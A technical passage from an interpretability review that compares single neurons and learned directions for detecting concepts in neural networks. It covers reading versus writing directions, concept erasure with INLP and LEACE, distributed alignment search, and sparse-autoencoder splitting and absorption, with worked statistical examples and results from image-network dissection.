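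Using a reading direction instead of a writing direction can reverse a conclusion. In Haufe's example, suppose the network's output is unit 1 minus unit 2. The concept moves the activations along (1, 0), which raises the output. But the gradient of the output is (1, −1), and its dot product with the reading direction (1, 2) is 1 − 2 = −1. TCAV with the Fisher direction would therefore score the concept as lowering the output on every input.

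In this example the two directions are 63 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues prove that they can be almost at right angles for every concept in a layer at once, even when the layer stores far more concepts than it has units and a linear score recovers each of them accurately. Their construction starts from many vectors **c**ᵢ of length 1, one for each concept, and two extra vectors **u** and **v**, all of them nearly at right angles to one another. Concept *i* has

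writing direction **a**ᵢ = **c**ᵢ + λ**u** and reading direction **b**ᵢ = **c**ᵢ + λ**v**.

With λ = 3 and four units, two concepts could have these vectors:

| | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Concept 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own concept's writing vector and 0 with the other's, so detection is perfect. But each vector has length √10, and the cosine between a concept's two vectors is 1/10, an angle of 84 degrees. The two writing vectors have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. Adding concept 1's reading vector raises the score of concept 1 by 10 and the score of concept 2 by 9. Adding concept 1's writing vector raises the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

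Such extreme cases require long vectors. For the score to be accurate, the dot product of a concept's reading and writing vectors has to be close to 1, and their cosine is that dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If no vector is longer than γ and the scores are accurate to within ε, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and a very small ε, the two directions are practically the same. Garg and colleagues show what is possible under the linear representation hypothesis, so the distance between the directions in a trained model has to be measured.

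Some methods optimise the writing direction itself. Wu and colleagues describe a supervised steering vector, trained so that adding it to the activations makes the model more likely to produce texts with the concept. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single vector, **w**, for both reading and writing. It computes the score ReLU(**w** · **x**) for each token, then adds **w** to the activations in proportion to the average of the text's highest scores. Sharing one vector does little harm when the best directions for reading and writing are close.

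### Removing a concept from the activations

A concept may occupy a subspace of several directions. One way to find it is to keep removing directions until no linear classifier can detect the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier for the concept, with weights **w**.
2. Remove the component along **w** from every vector: **x** → **x** − (**w** · **x**)**w**/|**w**|².
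3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until accuracy is no better than always guessing the commonest label.

The removed directions span the subspace. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word embeddings, labelling words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. A linear classifier at first separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds of removal its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender.

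Later work gives a different explanation for the number of rounds. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. If the average vectors are equal, the groups' average scores are equal too, because the average of a linear score over a group is the score of the group's average vector. With a convex loss, replacing each score by that common average can't increase the average loss. For a concept that is either present or absent, removing one direction, the difference in means, is therefore enough.

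INLP needs more rounds because it removes reading directions. In Haufe's example, the first classifier finds (1, 2). Removing that direction leaves (2, −1), which still separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.97, and a second round removes what is left of the activations. Removing the writing direction (1, 0) leaves only unit 2, which has no information about the concept. The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor measure of a concept's dimension. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the difference in means with one projection made gender about as hard to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did. The single projection also disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less, though INLP did better on one test of biased associations.

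*LEACE* also derives the smallest change that makes the averages equal, in mean squared distance:

*r*(**x**) = **x** − **W**⁺**PW**(**x** − **μ**)

**W** rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, **P** projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the labels, **W**⁺ undoes the rescaling, and **μ** is the overall average. With two groups the formula simplifies. If **d** is the difference in means and **f** is Fisher's direction, then

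*r*(**x**) = **x** − **d** (**f** · (**x** − **μ**))/(**f** · **d**).

The method measures the concept along the reading direction and subtracts it along the writing direction. In Haufe's example, it turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (−2*x*₂, *x*₂), which removes the concept from unit 1 but keeps the part of that unit's noise that unit 2 predicts. The mean squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for setting unit 1 to zero. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the common practice of projecting out a steering vector is a special case of this method, in which the activations are uncorrelated, with equal variance and an average of zero.

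A concept with *C* possible values has *C* average vectors, and the differences between them span at most *C* − 1 directions. For 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some information that a linear classifier could use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) obtains a subspace from a probe's weight matrix, which has one row per value. The method subtracts the average row and keeps the leading *C* − 1 singular vectors, the main directions in which the rows differ. This subspace is for reading, whereas the one spanned by the differences between averages is for writing. Neither subspace describes how the values are arranged inside it, for example along a curve, which a later section covers.

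A concept removed in this sense can still be detected in other ways. A small nonlinear network recovered gender with 85% accuracy after INLP. Applying a threshold to a linear score can also work. Suppose four inputs with the concept score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four without it all score 0. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression would ignore the score, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which depends on the ranking of the scores. Ravfogel and colleagues add that gender may be detectable among the nurses in a data set of biographies even when it is undetectable over the whole set, because the averages need to match only across all professions combined.

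### Learning a subspace by swapping activations

The methods so far compare activations with labels. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises the effect on the network's output. The researcher first writes a small program that might describe what the network computes, with the concept as one of its intermediate variables. Each training example is a pair of inputs, a base and a source. The program predicts what the output for the base should be if the variable took the value it has for the source.

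The search then looks for a subspace that makes the network behave the same way. If the columns of **U** are *k* directions of length 1, all at right angles, the swap is

**x**′ = **x**_base + **UU**ᵀ(**x**_source − **x**_base).

It replaces the part of the base's activation vector that lies in the subspace and keeps the rest. The network finishes its computation from **x**′, and gradient descent adjusts **U** until the network's outputs match the program's as often as possible. The method doesn't require labeled activations, but it does require a definite hypothesis and an output that depends on the variable.

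Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "*p* and *q*". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if unit 1 + unit 2 − 1.8 is positive. If the base has *p* false and *q* true, and the source has both true, giving the base the source's value of *p* should change the output to "true".

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum − 1.8 | Answer |
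|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with unit 1 swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with unit 2 swapped | −0.34 | 1.28 | −0.86 | False |
| Base swapped along (0.94, 0.34) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping either unit fails, so someone who tested only single units would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent *p* separately from *q*.

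In the original method, the researcher has to try different values of *k*. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead learns *k* during training, using an adjustable mask over the rotated coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalizes the method by allowing any learnable, invertible map in place of a rotation and adding a subspace for activity that doesn't matter to the program. More flexible maps can fit more hypotheses, so a successful swap is weaker evidence for any one of them. The section on interventions covers the results.

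### Where sparse autoencoders fit

Sparse autoencoders belong partly to each approach. Training one is a geometric method because it fits thousands of directions to the activations without regard to the original axes. Each latent has encoder weights for reading and a decoder direction for writing. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been confused about which is a feature's "true" direction, and under their account a feature has both. After training, however, researchers usually pick a single latent for a concept by its activations, as they would a neuron, and ignore combinations of latents.

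Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe what is lost in that step. They compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of labelled concepts and then use only those predictions to classify the input. Both kinds of model learn a set of directions **d**ᵢ and give each one a strength that can't be negative. The vectors that such a set can represent form a cone:

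{α₁**d**₁ + α₂**d**₂ + … : every αᵢ ≥ 0}

On this account, supervised and unsupervised methods differ in how they learn the cone. A bottleneck model learns one that matches labels, while an SAE learns one that can reconstruct the activations from a few latents at a time. A concept can be recovered from a set of latents if its direction lies in their cone, even if it isn't close to the direction of any single latent.

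For example, the cone of two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains every vector without negative coordinates. It includes the cat direction (0.6, 0.8) from the first section, which is 0.6 times the first latent's direction plus 0.8 times the second's. The cat direction's cosine with the closest single latent is only 0.8. The outdoor direction (0.8, −0.6) is outside the cone, even though the two latents span the whole plane.

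The labelled cone is useful as a reference because SAE training has no unique answer. Small changes to the number of latents or the sparsity can produce very different directions that rebuild the activations equally well. To check an SAE, Rocchi and colleagues take each concept direction **v** from a bottleneck model and look for a few latents that reproduce it, by minimising

|**v** − Σ αᵢ**d**ᵢ|² + λ Σ αᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0.

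The coverage score is the squared length of the reproduced vectors divided by that of the originals. Coverage alone is a poor test. For one image network on the ImageNet data set, it was 0.17 for a trained SAE and 0.87 for one with random weights, because random directions spread out widely and their cone covers much of the space. The trained latents were much better at predicting how strongly each labelled concept was present, explaining 71% of the variance compared with 32% for the random ones.

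The low coverage of the trained SAE may have another cause. A bottleneck model computes its scores by multiplying the activations by its concept vectors, so these vectors are reading directions, while an SAE's decoder holds writing directions. A concept that both models represent could therefore appear to be missing from the SAE's cone. Converting the bottleneck's vectors with Haufe's formula before the comparison would show how much of the gap this mismatch explains.

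## When a threshold on one unit misses a concept: the theory

A concept can be easy to read from a whole layer even if it is hard to detect from any single unit. Whether this happens depends on how many units' activations the concept changes, how much it changes them, and what else affects them.

The simplest model treats each unit's activation as normally distributed among inputs with the same label, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average that depends on whether the concept is present. A trained network usually gives the same activations each time it runs on the same input, so the variation around the average, or "noise", comes from everything else about the input that affects the unit. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) checked this model on the coordinates of layer outputs in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, using texts grouped by topic or sentiment.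 For more than 90% of units, the cumulative distribution stayed within 10 percentage points of the normal curve. A 10-point margin is a loose test of the top 0.5% of activations, and extreme values were somewhat more common than in a normal distribution. The model also doesn't fit a ReLU neuron that is zero on most inputs. The percentages below are therefore only a guide to real units.

### A small shift in many units

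Suppose a concept raises each of 100 units by 0.3 standard deviations, and the noise in each unit is independent of the others. For two normal distributions of scores, *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to

AUROC = Φ((μ₊ − μ₋)/√(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. This follows from the meaning of AUROC. If we draw one example with the concept and one without it, the difference between their scores is normal, with mean μ₊ − μ₋ and variance σ₊² + σ₋², and AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. For one unit it is Φ(0.3/√2) = 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

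If a threshold on that unit lets only 0.5% of inputs without the concept pass, it is 2.58 standard deviations above their average. It is 2.28 standard deviations above the average for inputs with the concept, so 1.1% of those pass.

Adding up all 100 activations gives a much better score. The shifts add up to 100 × 0.3 = 30. The variances of independent noise also add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √100 = 10, and the two groups are 3 standard deviations apart. AUROC rises to Φ(3/√2) = 0.98. The threshold that admits 0.5% of negatives is now 0.42 standard deviations below the average of the positives, so it catches 66% of them. In general, *N* units that each shift by δ give a separation of δ√*N*:

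| Units added up | Separation | AUROC | Positives caught at 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 5% |
| 25 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 66% |

*Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the reverse conversion, in which the separation is √2 times the *z*-score of the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.9, for example, corresponds to groups 1.8 standard deviations apart.

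If one input in ten contains the concept, precision at these thresholds is 20% for the single unit and 94% for the sum. Raising the single unit's threshold hardly helps. An activation of *t* multiplies the odds that the concept is present by exp(0.3*t* − 0.045). Reaching the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues required would take a *t* about 11 standard deviations above average, which practically never happens.

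Checking all 100 units for a peak doesn't help much either. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.5%, each unit's threshold has to rise to 3.89, and then only 1.6% of inputs with the concept have any unit above it. The problem is that the thresholds are so high. If we set each unit's threshold midway between its averages with and without the concept, the number of units above threshold separates the two groups of inputs by 2.4 standard deviations. With each unit's threshold set at a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the separation is less than 1 standard deviation.

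### Shared noise

The gain from adding units shrinks when their noise is correlated. If every pair of units has correlation *c*, the variance of the sum is *N*(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*), so

separation² = *N*δ²/(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*).

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations*, derive the same relationship for brain cells that are either on or off. They describe 0.1 as a typical correlation in the cortex and retina. With *c* = 0.1, the separation in the example falls from 3 to 0.91, AUROC falls to 0.74, and the threshold catches only 5% of positives. Even a correlation of 0.01 cuts the share caught from 66% to 33%. Adding units helps little once there are many more than 1/*c*, because the separation can't exceed δ/√*c*, which is 0.95 here.

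No other weighting of the units does better, because the shared noise moves them all together, exactly as the concept does. If the shared noise instead raises 50 of the units and lowers the other 50, it cancels out of the sum, and the separation is 3.16, slightly higher than with independent noise. The harm from shared noise depends on how far it lies along the concept's direction. According to *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022), researchers recording from living brains most often report the harmful kind of alignment, and its effect is greater in larger populations.

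In an artificial network, the shared noise includes any other concept whose direction overlaps with that of the concept of interest. Fisher's discriminant, which accounts for the correlations, can reduce this noise only if the noise's strength can also be measured along some other direction.

### A large shift in one unit

At the other extreme, the concept raises one unit by 4 standard deviations and doesn't change the other 99. That unit alone is then an excellent detector, with an AUROC of 0.998. The threshold that admits 0.5% of negatives catches 92% of positives.

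A researcher who computes a difference in means from 10 examples of each kind gets a worse detector. The estimate for each unit has an error with variance 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. The first coordinate of the estimated direction is close to 4, but the errors on all 100 units add about 100 × 0.2 = 20 to its squared length, which becomes 16 + 20 = 36. The true shift, projected onto this direction, is therefore about

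(4 × 4)/√36 = 2.67.

The AUROC is 0.97, and 54% of positives are caught. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the error rate is 9%, compared with 2% for the single unit.

If Δ is the length of the true shift, *N* the number of units and *m* the number of examples of each kind, the separation is approximately

Δ²/√(Δ² + 2*N*/*m*).

This agrees with a theorem for equal groups and independent noise in Fan and Fan (2008), *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*. They call the effect noise accumulation, because small errors in each unit add up over many units. More examples reduce it. With 72 of each kind, the number that Wu and colleagues used, the separation recovers to 3.7, but in a layer of 4,096 units the same number of examples gives only 1.4.

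The same formula applies to the earlier result for 100 small shifts. Δ is also 3 there, but that calculation assumed the researcher knew the right direction. If the researcher has to estimate it from 10 examples of each kind, the separation falls to 1.7 and the threshold catches 18% of positives. With 100 examples of each kind, the separation is 2.7 and the threshold catches 55%. The estimated direction still does far better than any single unit, but getting most of the benefit takes a reasonable number of labels.

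Ten examples with the concept and ten without are enough to find the single unit, since its estimated shift is 4, give or take 0.45, and the largest chance difference among the other 99 units is usually a little over 1. The unit could also be found without labels by looking at each unit's top examples. If one input in ten has the concept, 95% of the inputs above the threshold have it.

Fan and Fan recommend building the classifier from a few units, rather than one or all of them. They rank units by the *t*-statistic, which is the difference in means divided by its standard error, and keep only the strongest. They prove that, under certain conditions, this ranking finds exactly the units that matter as the number of examples grows.

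Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compare two tests for detecting a shift when nobody knows which measurements shift, one based on the sum of all the squared measurements and one based on the largest. For a large number *p* of measurements, the sum is close to optimal if more than about √*p* of them shift, and the maximum is optimal if fewer than about *p*^(1/4) do. With 10,000 measurements, these limits are 100 and 10. Between them, a better test looks for the threshold at which the number of measurements above it most exceeds the number expected by chance. These results are only a rough guide to choosing between a unit and a direction, because they concern detecting that something has shifted, without labelled examples to learn a direction from.

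### The limit set by a fixed quantile

A concept can also be too common for a method that selects a fixed share of activations. If the method selects the top fraction *q* of activations and the concept covers a larger fraction *p*, recall can't exceed *q*/*p*, however well the unit detects the concept.

Network Dissection uses *q* = 0.005. The overlap between a filter's mask and the concept is at most *q*, and their union is at least *p*, so

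IoU ≤ 0.005/*p*.

This falls below the 0.04 cut-off when *p* is more than 0.125, which gives the earlier limit of an eighth of the pixels.

Below that point, the cut-off is also stricter for more common concepts. A filter passes only if its precision exceeds 0.04(1 + *p*/*q*)/1.04. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, a precision of 8% is enough. In Bau and colleagues' data set, every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average, and a filter needs 74% precision to count as a detector for a colour that common. Differences between the numbers of colour and object detectors may therefore partly reflect how common the concepts are.

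These figures are approximate because the threshold comes from all the images, while the IoU includes only images with labels in the concept's category. If a quarter of the images have material labels and all of a filter's strongest activations are on those images, its mask covers 2% of their pixels. The limit is then 0.02/*p*, and a material could cover up to half of those pixels without being ruled out. Colours need no such adjustment because every image has colour labels. Enlarging the activation maps can also change the masks' area a little.

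### Concepts below the peak

Two concepts can activate the same unit at different strengths, and the stronger one then supplies all the top examples. Suppose a unit's average activation is 0 on ordinary texts, 3 on sports texts and 6 on finance texts, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. A threshold of 4.5 selects 93% of the finance texts and only 7% of the sports texts. But the band from 1.5 to 4.5 contains 87% of the sports texts and only 7% of each of the other two kinds, so the unit also carries information about sports.

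Scoring the unit over its whole range would not reveal this either. Its AUROC for sports is 0.98 against ordinary texts and 0.02 against finance texts, so its overall AUROC is 0.5 if ordinary and finance texts are equally common. A direction can solve the problem if another unit distinguishes sports from finance. If a second unit averages 6 on finance texts and 0 on the rest, subtracting it from the first gives an average score of 3 on sports texts and 0 on both ordinary and finance texts.

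Haider and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They picked the units with the highest activations for a topic, and different topics tended to occupy different ranges of the same unit's activation. On one unit, technology news stories with activations near the average were mostly about chips and processors, while those near the top of the range also had business themes, such as subscription prices. They propose describing a unit by a range for each concept, which is the concept's average activation plus or minus some number of standard deviations. The topics overlapped much more on lower-ranked units and in early layers. Their data sets also had at most 14 categories, and a unit that varied with hundreds of concepts could hardly have a separate range for each.

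In image networks with ReLU, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that lower activations tended to match general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and higher activations tended to match more specific objects. Oikarinen and Weng saw a related change. Their labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% showed rather different things. They partly expected this because their data set had few images of each specific concept, so the next images had to show something else once those ran out.

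A concept can also lower a unit's activation. If it shifts a unit by −4 standard deviations, almost all of the unit's top examples lack the concept. The AUROC is 0.002, but reversing the unit's sign raises it to 0.998. Differences in means and linear probes do this automatically by giving the unit a negative weight. Someone who inspects single units has to look at the lowest activations as well. A ReLU neuron can't go below zero, but a concept can still switch off a neuron that is otherwise active. Units that can go negative can represent one concept with high positive activations and another with strongly negative ones. A later section covers negative activations in real models.

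### Splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders can divide one concept among several latents, although they are supposed to give each concept its own. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small autoencoder corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one, with little overlap between them, so "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". If five latents each cover a fifth of a concept, each can have perfect precision, but none can have recall above 20%.

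Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to label correctly. In one autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". To detect splits automatically, they trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Such splits do little harm if the researcher finds and combines all the parts.

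Absorption is harder to notice. In another autoencoder for the same model, one latent was active on most words beginning with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but was inactive on "short". A latent for variants of "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component for "starts with S". That component was about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the first-letter concept to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the component, ablating the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

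Training can produce this result because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a specific concept never occurs without a general one, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". The two concepts' directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and each concept has strength 1 when present.

| Latents active on "short" | Activations | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
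| One latent along the combined direction | √2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial data set with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's latent was inactive on inputs that contained both. The general concept was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so the general latent missed a fifth of the inputs that contained its concept. Its decoder direction was still correct, so the error affected detecting the concept but not adding it to the activations.

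Chanin and colleagues tested several hundred language-model autoencoders and found absorption in all of them, with more in the wider and sparser ones. No single latent matched a linear probe on the model's own activations. The sparsest autoencoders tended to give latents with high precision and low recall, a pattern that top examples cannot reveal. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

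Absorption may occur even when neither concept contains the other. Zhang and colleagues re-examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. In one, the latent that best covered the letter "s" missed 682 words or word pieces beginning with it. Of these, 306 activated a latent for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding", where "st" is not at the start. For nearly all the absorbing latents, about half of what activated them did not begin with the relevant letter. In Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring latents, the main latent usually had a positive score on the missed words but fell outside the top *k*. A researcher could therefore recover many of these cases by reading the scores before the autoencoder discards the rest.

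Splitting and absorption are properties of the autoencoder's axes, and the original activations may still have a single direction for the concept. A probe on those activations, or on many latents together, can detect the letter "s" in "short" even though the main latent for that letter does not.

### Why the unit axes may be special

A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which can make the unit axes special. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which invertible linear changes to a layer's activations before the nonlinear function can be matched by an invertible linear change after it. Without a nonlinear function, any invertible matrix qualifies. With a ReLU, the only changes that qualify are those that reorder the units, multiply each by a positive number, or do both.

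The vectors (1, −1) and (1, −2) both become (1, 0) after a ReLU. If we first rotate them by 90 degrees, they become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The rotated layer therefore gives different outputs for two inputs that have the same output in the original layer, and no change to later weights can make the two layers equivalent. Later weights can compensate for tripling a unit's value before the ReLU, because ReLU(3*x*) = 3 ReLU(*x*).

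This shows that the ReLU distinguishes the unit axes from other directions. Elhage and colleagues stress that such a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that training will align concepts with it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that trained activations tend to cluster around the axes that the activation function favours. In image networks, rotating the axes also makes units harder to label when the layer ends in a ReLU (see the section on labelled images).

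Other evidence suggests the alignment is only partial. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained image network to the late layers of another with the same design. If both networks had the same concepts on their units, differing only in order and scale, reordering and rescaling the units would be enough to connect them. When they connected the networks this way, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tested, but it hardly fell at all with an unrestricted linear connection. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly concludes that the choice of axes matters, but that a network doesn't need one particular set of axes to reach the same accuracy.

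The argument doesn't apply to the residual stream of a transformer, where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. The latents of a sparse autoencoder do have special axes, partly because of the sparsity penalty. A vector with coordinates (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours axes that represent the usual activations with few latents. This can align latents with concepts, but it also causes absorption.

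### Detection, separation and approximation

The claim that a network has a latent for a concept can be weak or strong, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three versions of it. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and compare it with the set of inputs that activate a latent, or that activate every latent in a group at once.

| Term | Requirement | In other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Every input with the concept activates the latents | Recall of 1 |
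| Separation | No other input in the data activates them all | Recall and precision of 1 |
| Approximation | The match also holds outside the data, with an error of at most ε | Small error over the activation space |

Detection alone is easy to achieve, since a latent that is active on every input detects every concept. Whether separation is possible depends on the shapes of the two sets of activation vectors, those with the concept and those without it. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can separate a concept only if such a boundary can divide all the inputs with the concept from all those without it. A group of latents has several boundaries and can separate the concept if no other input lies in the concept's convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the concept's points and the straight line between any two points in the region.

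For example, let the concept be the single point (0, 0), and let the other inputs be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the centre from all four outer points, but two latents together can, if one is active where *x* + *y* < 0.5 and the other where *x* + *y* > −0.5. Each is also active on two of the outer points, so its precision is one third, but only the centre activates both. A latent that looks polysemantic can therefore be a necessary part of a precise detector.

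If the sets are swapped, so that the four outer points are the concept, their convex hull contains the centre. A rule that requires every latent in a group to be active then can't include all four points without including the centre too. A rule that requires only one of several latents to be active would work, as it would for a concept that an autoencoder has split. Concepts that lie along a closed curve, which a later section covers, pose the same difficulty. These results show which detectors are possible if the latents can be chosen freely, not which ones training will find. They also apply only to ReLU latents. In a Top-K autoencoder, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents, so the region where it is active can have a more complicated shape.

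Approximation matters when a detector receives new kinds of input. Suppose a latent is active whenever *x* > 2, and every input in the data with *x* > 2 is a picture of a dog. The latent separates dogs from everything else in the data, but it would also be active on a wolf with *x* = 10. To approximate the concept, the latents would need boundaries on every side of the dogs, including sides where the data contains no other animals.

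Zhang and colleagues prove that if a concept fills a convex region, a large enough group of latents can approximate it as closely as desired. For a region with a smoothly curved surface in *r* dimensions, their bound on the error with *m* latents is proportional to *m*^(−2/(*r* − 1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions, 32 times as many in eleven, and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 101.

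## Tests on labelled images

Data sets of labelled images let researchers compare single filters with combinations of filters on hundreds of concepts. Most of these tests used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), two fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7) and an output layer with one unit for each class. Current vision models are much larger and often designed differently, so results for AlexNet may not apply to them.

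### What Network Dissection found

Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels on a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. For each filter, online raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The phrases came either from Network Dissection or from people who had described the same filters for Zhou and colleagues.

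| Layer | Filters in the comparison | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The comparison covers only filters whose human description a first group of raters had accepted, and the percentages for human descriptions come from a second group. In conv5, the 71% is therefore about 138 filters, or 54% of the layer. The low scores in early layers partly reflect the data set, which has few labels for the simple patterns that those filters detect. Some disagreements are also mild. For example, a filter that a person had described as "horizontal lines" received the label "crosswalk". The raters saw only the most active regions, so the check measures precision near the peak, and a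 filter labelled "crosswalk" could pass it while missing most crosswalks.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether filters match concepts better than other directions do. An earlier study by Szegedy and others had found no such difference between single units and random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations at each position in conv5 by a random rotation matrix, so that every new coordinate mixed all the filters, and ran Network Dissection on the new coordinates. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was smaller.

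The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, since the next layer could undo the rotation. The number of detectors therefore depends on how well concepts line up with the axes, not on how well the network can tell things apart.

Comparisons between networks support this conclusion. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% compared with 50.0%). Tripling the number of filters in conv5, along with some changes to the later layers, produced many more detectors but slightly lower accuracy. Bau and colleagues expected many concepts to match combinations of units, but chose to measure only how well single units match single concepts.

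### Net2Vec: the best filter against a combination

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best filter for each concept with a learned combination of all the filters in its layer. They used Bau and colleagues' labelled images and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

Their segmentation test used the 682 concepts with pixel labels. Each filter *k* had the same kind of threshold *T*ₖ as in Network Dissection, which only 0.5% of its activations exceed. At each position, let *I*ₖ be 1 if the filter's activation is above *T*ₖ and 0 otherwise. The combination marks the position as part of the concept if

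σ(Σ *w*ₖ*I*ₖ) > ½,

which means that the weighted sum is positive. Training chose the weights separately for each concept. The combination therefore receives only a list of the filters that passed their thresholds, and no information about how far each activation was above or below its threshold.

In the classification test, the task was to decide whether a concept appeared anywhere in a picture. Fong and Vedaldi averaged each filter's activation over the picture and trained a linear classifier on these averages, without thresholding individual filters. The test covered 1,189 concepts and gave equal weight to pictures with and without the concept. The table shows how often the combination did at least as well as the single filter on held-out pictures.

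| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less surprising than they look, because a combination can copy any filter by giving all the others a weight of zero. If a combination does worse than the best filter, either training failed to find good weights or the weights didn't work on new pictures. The size of the improvement is more informative. For colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single filters.

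Part of the advantage of combinations in segmentation comes from the threshold. One filter's mask covers only 0.5% of positions, which limits its IoU for common concepts, as the previous section showed. A combination can cover a larger area by joining the masks of many filters. A colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average, so covering it completely would take about 18 masks, even if they never overlapped.

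The number of filters needed for segmentation varied a lot between categories. In conv5, the IoU peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects, and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, using more than 8 filters lowered the score, probably because training became less stable. The large number for colours may be due more to the 0.5% threshold than to how the network represents colour.

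The IoU in this test also counts only pictures that contain the concept. If a combination marks dogs correctly but also marks cats in pictures without dogs, its score does not drop. Single filters are scored the same way, so the comparison is fair, but neither score measures how well the detector would work on all pictures.

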